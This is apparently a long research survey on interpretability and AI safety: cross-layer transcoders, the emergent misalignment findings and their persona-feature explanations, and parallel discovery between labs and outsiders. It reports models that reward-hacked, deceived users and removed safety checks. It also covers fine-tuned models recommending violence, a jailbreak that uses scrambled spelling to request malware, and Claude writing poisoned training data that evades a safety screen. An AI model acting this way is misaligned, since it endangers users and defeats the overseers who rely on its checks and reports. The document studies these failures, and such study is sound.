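Errors can also hide the important part of a computation. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling to get past Claude's safeguards, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Features can be too narrow as well. The team wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They deal with this by grouping similar features by hand, which is laborious and leaves room for wishful interpretation.

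A deeper objection is that a cross-layer transcoder can produce the right output through the wrong steps, and the sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose layer 1 represents "Copenhagen" and layer 2 computes "Denmark" from it. An accurate description needs two features. If each has strength 1 and writes a vector of length 1, and $c = 1$, the penalty is $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$, leaving out the factor $\lambda$. But a single "Copenhagen" feature in layer 1 could write both vectors, with a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of only $\tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$. Both versions reproduce the layers perfectly, so training favors the second, which omits the separate step of computing "Denmark".

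An ordinary transcoder can't take this shortcut because its features write only to their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the danger. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. Shorter graphs are easier to read, but they could omit the step that matters for a safety question, such as whether a model considered deceiving someone before it answered.

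### The tools outside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools on 29 May, two months after the paper. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside group. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays attribution graphs for open models that already have transcoders, and lets users change a feature's strength and observe the effect. Users can also make graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Neuronpedia also hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, an interpretability company. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the greater-than task because its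 circuit was already well known.

The 2024 design needs less compute, which is one reason for outsiders to prefer it. Anthropic's small model needed transcoders for 17 layers. Ordinary transcoders would have 17 output matrices, one per layer, while the cross-layer version has $17 + 16 + \dots + 1 = 153$. Anthropic found the cross-layer version better on all its measures and considered it worth the extra compute, but said that ordinary transcoders, or even plain neurons, could give useful graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, used ordinary transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to trace circuits in the open Qwen-3 models.

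## Emergent misalignment and the internal features behind it, from 2025

In February 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it also began to praise Nazis and propose enslaving humanity. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their co-authors called this effect *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. By August, three teams with ties to frontier labs had traced the effect to directions in the model's activations.

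### An accident with insecure code

Betley's group was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that a model trained on risky gambles had called itself "risk-seeking", though the training data contained no such word. The group then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed vulnerability. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40.

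That second score made the researchers curious. Betley's wife and co-author, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. When they wrote a prompt in which the user had had enough of their husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Nadaf (2026) warns in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that rates from different sets of questions are not comparable.

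Three comparisons helped to isolate the cause. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from April 2025, Evans reported no misalignment when the answers contained secure code, and almost none when the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and it seemed to matter that the user didn't know the code was unsafe. A model trained to accept harmful requests also behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them.

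In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. His group had also asked people to guess the outcome without revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it. The survey was small, but Evans thought most researchers were surprised too.

Another outside group, in Stuttgart, came close to the same finding that month. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to trivia questions. On unrelated prompts, GPT-4o's average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 and Gemini's from 0.20 to 0.32. The group suggested that the models had gone from learning wrong facts to inferring wrong norms.

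This is probably a parallel discovery of the basic effect, but the Stuttgart evidence is weaker. The Stuttgart group used many provocative prompts, such as one asking why someone might believe in white superiority, and scored only the most toxic of ten answers to each. Betley's group got its results with neutral questions and ran controls that narrowed down the cause. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), a later paper that Vaugrante co-wrote, credits both groups.

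### Three accounts of the mechanism

In two papers from June 2025, Edward Turner (not the Turner who developed activation addition), Anna Soligo, Neel Nanda and their co-authors first made the effect easier to study. They trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

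The group could even produce the effect by changing one weight matrix $W$ with a *rank-1 adapter*, which consists of two learned vectors, $a$ and $b$. For an input $x$, the changed matrix gives

$$(W + b a^{\top})x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b.$$

Training can therefore only add a fixed direction $b$, in an amount that depends on the input. This resembles steering, except that the direction and the amount are learned.

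Soligo and her co-authors then subtracted the mean activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an ordinary model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing it from models trained on other datasets made them more aligned, so the researchers called the direction convergent.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after training it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

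The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions of the model reduced such answers. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthened the characters most likely to give them.

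The third account, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme at the end of July. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, describes how Chen's group instructed a model to be evil and then to be helpful, asked it the same neutral questions each time, and also took a difference of means. They called the result a *persona vector* and made others for sycophancy and inventing facts. They could also use the vectors to predict which training datasets would strengthen a trait.

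Subtracting a vector while the model ran weakened the trait but also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector *during fine-tuning* avoided this drop. Suppose fitting some bad training data requires a reading of 3 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to produce the 3. If researchers add the 3 themselves, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the reading returns to 0 when the researchers stop.

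By the same reasoning, subtracting 3 during training would force the weights to supply 6, and the model would keep that 6 afterwards. Nadaf describes a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this prediction. Steering a model *away* from such a direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

| Work | First public in 2025 | Models | What the researchers contrasted |
|---|---|---|---|
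| Soligo and co-authors | June | Small open models | Misaligned and aligned answers from a badly trained model |
| Wang and colleagues | June | GPT-4o | The same model before and after bad training |
| Chen and colleagues | July | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Answers under instructions to be evil and to be helpful |

### Whether the three groups found the same object

Nobody can compare all three directions by measuring the angles between them, because each model has its own coordinates and GPT-4o's weights are private. Researchers saw similar effects when they added or removed each direction, but different directions can have similar effects.

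*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives a more direct comparison within one model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. The feature that best accounted for the model's misalignment had a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with directions found by Chen's method. For two random directions in a space that size, the similarity would typically differ from zero by only about 0.02. The overlap is therefore real, but one direction accounts for just 3% of the other's squared length. Earlier work had found similarities of up to about 0.4, which is still far from a match.

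OpenAI's own results also point to several related directions. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas a sarcasm feature did make it less accurate. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions) in every model studied. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

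*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to a single shared direction. In one open model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, much as Soligo's group had found, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. The convergent direction may therefore be specific to datasets of bad advice. Other models could still have a shared component, since in GPT-4o the toxic persona feature became more active after training on either bad advice or insecure code.

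Even if the models share a direction, they may compute it differently. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that the 2025 work did not establish whether the same attention heads and neurons were responsible in each model.

### A follow-up and a race

The labs followed Betley's group on emergent misalignment rather than discovering it in parallel. OpenAI's announcement of 18 June 2025, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, openly builds on the group's paper. OpenAI extended the result to wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

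The search for the mechanism was much closer to a parallel discovery, though all three teams built on Betley's paper. OpenAI's announcement links to the open models from Turner's group, and Wang and colleagues describe that group's papers as concurrent. They also cite Soligo's direction in support of their own approach, so they knew about it before they finished writing. They could hardly have copied it, because they found their features by a different method and a much larger set of experiments.

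The OpenAI team thanked Owain Evans and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey for feedback, and both co-wrote the persona vectors paper, which appeared a few weeks later. The three projects therefore belong in the "shared people or conversations" grade.

OpenAI's team considered the result a point in favour of sparse autoencoders, three months after Nanda's team at DeepMind had given them lower priority. With the autoencoder, researchers could quickly get an idea of what the directions meant by looking up the texts that activated them. The main persona features also ranked among the top 100 when the team used only the training data, without the questions that revealed the misalignment. But Soligo, Nanda and their co-authors had needed only a difference of means to find a direction that controlled the behaviour, once they knew which answers were misaligned.

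### Misalignment from reward hacking

Betley's data was artificial, since developers do not normally train a model to sabotage its users' code. *Reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, happens in ordinary training. OpenAI tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It found no broad misalignment on its main test, but the models were more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the version of GPT-4o trained to cheat.

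In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in more realistic training could lead to broad misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like conversations but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when Anthropic used training documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Outside researchers followed up, including the UK AI Security Institute, whose post on the same effect outside a company's own training is cited in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

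Anthropic later studied how such training data might evade detection. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported that Claude could write data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

### Competing explanations

On the persona account, training data is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Evans compares two candidates, one that is malicious in general and one that is malicious only when writing code. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability after training:

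$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{general})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})}.$$

Both characters would write insecure code, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The second ratio is large because human-written text contains many characters who are malicious in general and very few who sabotage Python functions but are otherwise good. This also explains why requesting insecure code removes most of the effect, since a helpful assistant would then write it too.

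A related explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and her co-authors later argued that it is a more stable solution and achieves a lower training loss. Evans adds that none of the training examples discourages bad behaviour outside the narrow task. If this explanation is right, a model could misbehave broadly without representing anything like a character.

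In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues in Chicago reject the idea of a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt's activation in the model before fine-tuning was from the average for the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less evil the model's answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict later misalignment. Evans had already reported that questions formatted like the coding examples produced more misaligned answers.

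The Chicago group averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer, so the correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts. Their comparison with a model told to be evil is also less clear than they suggest. That model showed almost no relationship with distance on average, but the four results ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In one model, Olmo, the relationship was as strong after an evil prompt as after fine-tuning. Distance might also determine when a persona appears, in which case the two accounts would be compatible.

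*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It suggests testing this by training on harmful data while forcing the model to keep each character's questionnaire answers unchanged. If the assistant still becomes malicious, emergent misalignment does not require the collapse.

Nadaf, an independent researcher, tried to determine whether broad misalignment comes from a persona or is a by-product of changing weights that many behaviours share. He told an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model that the speaker was reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of persona directions before any bad training. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%.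 This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses directions the model already had. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the task.

Nadaf also tested spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. If the data is evidence about a character, then bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. His main measure, which counted only how much more probable misaligned answers became, rose as predicted, by 12.6 units more than when he merged four separately trained models. When he also subtracted the change for aligned answers, the result reversed to −9.2, and the rate of misaligned answers did not reliably increase.

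Some of the effect may depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of the improvement came from a difference in answer length. OpenAI had reported a similarly quick realignment using 120 examples of secure code. A test with matched answer lengths would show whether that result also depends on length.

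Steering alone can't show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning may work differently. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how far unsafe behaviour spread depended on which layers the researchers fine-tuned, and steering did not reproduce this pattern. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the cause as contested, partly because research groups use different models and training methods. It offers a common benchmark that pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one and measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

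## What the cases show about bottlenecks and the spread of ideas

The earlier cases include both follow-ups and parallel discoveries, as the work on emergent misalignment did. The table compares each outside result with the closest one from a large AI company. It leaves out pairs in which neither group was a lab's own team, such as the two Matryoshka autoencoders.

| Result | Outsiders' first public version | Lab counterpart | Gap | Common ancestor | Grade | Smallest set-up that sufficed |
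|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding intermediate layers | August 2020 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 71 months, outsider first | – | Open follow-up | GPT-2, no training |
| Finding truth without labels | December 2022 | Anthropic, June 2025 | 30 months, outsiders first | ARC's 2021 report | Open follow-up | Existing models and a linear probe |
| Algorithm behind grokking | August 2022 | Meta AI, January 2023 | 5 months, outsiders first | OpenAI's grokking paper | Open follow-up | A one-layer transformer |
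| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | None published | – | – | – | GPT-J's weights and an OpenAI account |
| Truth directions | April 2023 | None at the time | – | Contrast-consistent search | – | An open model with 6.7 billion parameters |
| One-way recall of facts | September 2023 | Anthropic, August 2023 | 1 month, lab first | None known | Shared people | About $100 per experiment |
| Sparse autoencoders on a language model | 5 July 2023 | Anthropic, 4 October 2023 | 91 days, outsiders first | *Toy Models*; Conjecture's report | Shared people | Pythia-70M, under an hour on one graphics processor |
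| Transcoders | 30 April 2024 | Anthropic, January 2024 | 3 months, lab first | – | Open follow-up | GPT-2 small |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | OpenAI, June 2025 | 4 months, outsiders first | – | Open follow-up | 6,000 examples for fine-tuning GPT-4o |
| The direction that controls it | June 2025 | OpenAI, June 2025 | Same month | The February 2025 paper | Shared people | Small open models |

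Outsiders published first in five of the eight cases in the table that have a counterpart. In four of those five, the company's researchers already knew the outside result, so sparse autoencoders are the only parallel discovery in which outsiders published first. In each of the three parallel discoveries, the two groups published within 91 days of each other. The gaps are short partly because a group that publishes later than that has usually heard of the first result and counts as a follower. Someone was in contact with both groups in all three, so no pair in the table qualifies for either of the two strictest grades.

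### Five accounts of the bottleneck

The last column of the table is strong evidence against compute being the main constraint, because if it were, the labs should nearly always come first. Small experiments matter more because some of their results hold in large models. Nanda told Filan that Anthropic's team found induction heads in models with only two layers. These heads continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it before. The team then found them in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

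If access to models were scarce, that would also favour the labs, at least until somebody released similar weights. The truth-direction papers of 2023 fit this fairly well, since most of them used models that Meta had released. But outsiders discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, whose weights they have never seen. Labs also had all the access they needed to look for truth directions, but published nothing comparable in 2023.

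If getting the ideas to work is harder than having them, the group with the best engineers should succeed first. This explains the later stage of the work better than the earlier one, because only Anthropic and OpenAI trained dictionaries with millions of features on their own commercial models. The earlier evidence is mixed. Conjecture failed with a real language model in 2022, and Sharkey later suspected that the training was at fault, but the outside group that succeeded in July 2023 was small and its runs were cheap.

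If good ideas were scarce, anyone might discover one first, and others would take a long time to catch up. The logit lens appears to fit this pattern, but sparse autoencoders do not, since Anthropic had listed the approach publicly a year earlier and academics had applied a version of it to BERT in 2021. ARC's contest is another counterexample, because 16 prizewinners submitted versions of one idea. The shortage also seems to be of people when viewed from inside a lab. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them.

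In most of these cases, the bottleneck was a lack of close attention to the question. On this account, the first discoverer is whoever happens to look, whatever their resources. OpenAI plotted the circle in its grokking network but did not pursue it, and Nanda spent weeks studying it during a holiday. Betley's group found emergent misalignment because its members wondered about an odd score. Anthropic reported one-way recall in passing, while Berglund's group devoted a paper to it.

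This account is too easy to apply afterwards, since anyone who finds something must have been looking. A fairer test is whether results cluster after somebody draws attention to a question. They did after the emergent misalignment paper, when three teams published accounts of the mechanism within six months, but not after the logit lens, whose first repair came 31 months later. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also fit the account poorly, because both already had Anthropic's attention. Outsiders may have published detailed results sooner because their projects were smaller and quicker to finish.

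### Results from one side only

Some experiments need resources that only a lab has. Anthropic's influence-function study required a large model's original training data, and its attribution graphs required Claude's weights. In the more recent *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had an AI agent repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the model's score on an automated safety audit reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because Anthropic does not share unfinished models.

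Labs can also check whether a result from small models holds at full scale. Wen and colleagues developed training methods on open models with at most four billion parameters, work that many outsiders could have done. They then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

Glitch tokens are the clearest example of a result that no lab pursued in public, although OpenAI fixed the ones in ChatGPT within days. A company will repair an odd word that breaks its product, but it has little reason to write a paper about it. Truth directions are harder to explain this way, since a lie detector would be valuable to any lab. DeepMind tried to build one from contrast-consistent search, but it published a case against the method.

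### How ideas travelled

Much of the overlap came from researchers working on the same published problems. The Berkeley group took its question from ARC's report, and *Toy Models of Superposition* pointed two teams towards the same strategy. Forum posts then spread partial answers faster than papers could. The best example is Conjecture's unfinished work, which gave the outside group of 2023 its starting point.

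That group's paper also shows that outsiders can now assemble much of a project from public models, data, and methods. Cunningham and colleagues used EleutherAI's Pythia models and its public text dataset, the Pile. They scored features with OpenAI's published method and chose which features to edit with another group's algorithm, Automated Circuit Discovery. They also released their own code. Other researchers who start with the same resources are likely to run similar experiments, because those resources make some experiments much easier than others.

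Shared software has the same effect. When Filan interviewed him, Nanda was working independently and producing resources for newcomers to the field, including TransformerLens, a free library for reading and editing the activations of open models. Researchers can also pick up a lab's practices from software without ever reading its papers, which may be how the Fudan group came to use Anthropic's "ghost gradients".

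Fellowships connect outsiders to the labs more directly. MATS scholars worked on glitch tokens, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and the mentor for the transcoder work was at DeepMind. Anthropic's own fellowship produced the work on persona vectors and contributed to both studies of automated researchers described here. It is hard to say whether these fellows count as outsiders, because they are not permanent staff but the lab helps to choose their questions.

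People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Nanda, Hoagy Cunningham and Collin Burns all worked at a frontier lab after writing their papers outside one. In such cases, a later lab paper on the same subject is weak evidence that the lab would have reached the idea without the outsider.

Even a rumour can help a rival, who learns from it that a problem can be solved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company began work on a mathematical proof after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, though he said the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI also said it had not looked at the user data of two researchers involved in the dispute, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve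 its models. Contact through product use is new, and an acknowledgements section would not reveal it. No case in AI safety is known to have involved it, though many outside researchers now write their code with a lab's model.

### Delays that hide who was first

Every date in the table is a publication date, which is a poor guide to when a lab had its result. For example, Anthropic described the idea of transcoders in an informal update in January 2024, alongside early results from applying autoencoders to an eight-layer model. If it had waited until its full paper in March 2025, the MATS group would seem to have been 11 months ahead instead of three months behind.

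Some researchers hold work back on purpose. Nanda told Filan that he would be very concerned about publishing anything closely tied to making frontier models better, but was more relaxed about work on small models and general techniques. He was worried because the designers of a new kind of network had compared it with induction heads, and he thought Anthropic's paper on those heads might have inspired the design. This was his own view, given before he joined DeepMind, and not a lab's policy. But if lab staff reason the same way, the work they are most likely to keep private is on the largest models, where labs have the greatest advantage. Outsiders would then look stronger relative to the labs in the public record than they really are.

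Rivalry can also determine when a result is published. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture in computational complexity, on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Copying is unlikely, since the two proofs establish different bounds (Anthropic's is slightly stronger). It seems more likely that OpenAI had a proof ready, or nearly ready, and published it after seeing Anthropic's. If so, the order of release is almost no evidence of the order of discovery.

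### Lone results, and researchers who do not add up

The table collects near-misses, which people notice because two groups that publish the same result in the same month tend to write posts about it and thank each other. A result that only one group was pursuing rarely draws comment.

Including pairs outside the labs, the earlier sections describe about ten plausible parallel discoveries. If safety results are duplicated at the 2.5% rate typical of science, ten duplicates would take only about 400 results, and the field has almost certainly produced more than that since 2020. The cases are therefore compatible with nearly every result having a single discoverer, but also with much more duplication than anyone has recorded, because a team that is beaten to a result may publish nothing, as happened with the Othello results.

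Nate Soares, a longtime alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect results that only one person or group finds. He argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. He thinks the space of possible approaches is enormous and people need an intuition to guide them through it, so each new person with a promising intuition sets off in a new direction and does little to speed up those already at work. If every direction took 30 years to succeed, hiring more people would not make the first success come any sooner.

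Soares is talking about people who open new directions, and he sets incremental work aside, so the table is weaker evidence against him than it first appears. Most of the parallel discoveries here came after somebody else had opened the direction, and he could reasonably call them incremental. ARC's contest is better evidence against him, since it asked for new approaches to a theoretical problem, although every entrant had started from the same report. Both views can be right if duplication is common in experimental work on a shared agenda and rare in the choice of agenda.

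### Whether AI research agents raise duplication

AI agents make attempts at research much cheaper. In Chen and colleagues' study an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150. More attempts mean more repeats, even if agents choose their ideas as variedly as people do. Under the Poisson model, if each possible result has $\mu$ discoverers on average, the share of discoveries that are made more than once is

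$$1 - \frac{\mu e^{-\mu}}{1 - e^{-\mu}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.05$ the share is 2.5%. Ten times as many attempts would raise it to 23%. If the agents put all of those attempts into half of the possible results, the share would rise to 42%, and the proportion of possible results that anybody finds would fall from 39% to 32%. The formula ignores that researchers read each other's work, so real rates would be lower, but it separates the effect of more attempts from the effect of narrower ones.

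In mathematics and computer science, models from different labs have already reached the same result at the same time. In October 2026, for example, they produced two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's model found the core algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

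In safety research, the best evidence comes from the two Anthropic studies. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The Claude agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000. One of their better methods, which closed 93%, started from contrast-consistent search, the Berkeley method that DeepMind had given up on.

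To see whether the agents settled on the same ideas, the team sorted every idea into 11 families and measured the spread across agents by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$. Nine agents in nine families would score 3.2 bits. Six in one family and three in another would score 0.9. When the agents chose for themselves, they quickly gathered in a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. When the team gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, they stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a better score.

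These agents could read each other's findings on a shared forum, so their agreement was not independent. But in a preliminary experiment, the team asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and that pool was also skewed towards self-training. Some of the convergence must therefore come from the model itself rather than the forum.

Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence. They had groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, and collected 1,601 methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this to the agents all drawing on the dominant literature on each problem.

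The two studies reached different conclusions about whether convergence does harm. In the second, groups that explored more widely did not score higher, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help. The tasks may explain the difference. Sycophancy already has well-known treatments, and an agent that reads about them and refines one may lose little by ignoring the rest. Removing the agents' shared forum lowered the best sycophancy result from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, which hints that reading each other's work helped the agents more than working independently. But this comparison used only one run of each kind, and repeated runs varied by more than this gap.

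Using a different company's model might not restore much variety. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five models and five agent designs, and measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning. The average distance between two ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from two different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570. GPT-5.4, the only commercial model tested, produced the most concentrated ideas of the five. The agents' ideas were more concentrated than human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. The gap between the agents' ideas and human papers is modest, and some of it could reflect similar writing rather than similar thinking, since the measure compares texts.

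A lab that judges ideas one at a time won't notice when they resemble each other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new against the literature and still follow a handful of templates when read together. Selecting for novelty can counter this. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64 out of 100. The human researchers' ideas had scored 36, so by this judge's ratings the agents were already at least as original as people. In the safety audits, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

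Agents also make it harder to tell a parallel discovery from a copy. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Gupta and Pruthi that AI-generated research ideas often repeat earlier work without crediting it. If two groups' agents propose the same method, both may be repeating a third group's paper that neither group has read.

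## How much a finding was worth if others were about to make it

The *counterfactual value* of a discovery is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without its discoverer. If two people or two AI agents would have found the same thing within weeks of each other, either one's work might have had little counterfactual value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom judges all research this way in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is whatever people gain by having the information sooner.

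Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. If someone else would soon have proved the theorem, having it early helps only if people use it at once or build urgent further work on it. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he concludes that researchers should leave timeless questions to later people or machines and work on questions where timing matters, such as AI safety. This assumes a first-rate mathematician could do comparably useful work on AI safety, which may often be false.

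John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, advises people who want a high counterfactual impact to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making, instead of the famous ones that several people made independently. One of his tentative examples is Claude Shannon's information theory, because the nearest earlier work was 20 years old and lacked its central ideas.

It is hard to confirm that nobody else was close to a finding, because rivals usually stop once they see the answer, so the best evidence comes from discoveries that stayed hidden. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his lens-making methods secret in the seventeenth century, and other makers took decades to match his microscopes. Gregor Mendel was also decades ahead with his laws of inheritance, but hardly anyone noticed them until other scientists had found them again, so his lead changed little. Logical induction is a plausible example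 from AI safety theory of a finding that nobody else was close to making. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors published this method in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. They built on earlier work at their own institute, but there is no sign of a rival group close behind.

### Value as delay avoided

Bostrom's idea can be written as

$$V = b\,T + Q,$$

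where $b$ is the benefit per year of having the result, $T$ is the number of years by which the discoverer brought it forward, and $Q$ is the value of any difference in quality or direction. Suppose a monitoring method prevents $2 million of damage a year and would otherwise have appeared six months later. Then $bT$ is $1 million. If the later version would have been better and its absence holds the field back, $Q$ is negative.

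For the two sparse-autoencoder papers of 2023, $T$ has an upper limit. If Anthropic's work was independent, its paper would have come out on 4 October even without the outside group, so removing the outside paper would have delayed the result by at most 19 days, or 91 counting from the group's first forum post. This limit is approximate because the two teams were in contact, and Anthropic might have been slower without the other group.

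Removing Anthropic's paper instead would not have delayed the basic result at all. But if the next group would have needed another three years, removing both papers would have delayed it by about three years, even though the separate delays add up to only 19 days. Each group's work looks nearly worthless because the other's could replace it. A funder should use the separate figures when deciding whether to support one more group, and the joint figure when deciding whether to support the subject at all.

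### From one pair to the next project

A researcher choosing a new project wants to know how long it would take someone else to do it if they didn't. A past pair of parallel discoveries is only indirect evidence of this, because the time between them is specific to that finding. It helps estimate how often rivals turn up for projects of that kind.

Clancy estimates the wait from the measured rates of duplication. If rivals have a 3% chance each year of making a discovery, the chance that none of them has made it after 20 years is 54%. At 10% a year, his illustrative figure for an important idea, it is 12%:

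$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54, \qquad 0.90^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

The median wait is about 23 years in the first case and under seven in the second. Clancy assumes that a project takes one year, so his 3% is an annual chance. If a project takes two years and the 3% covers both, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years rises to 74%. He also warns that the chance of discovery may not stay constant.

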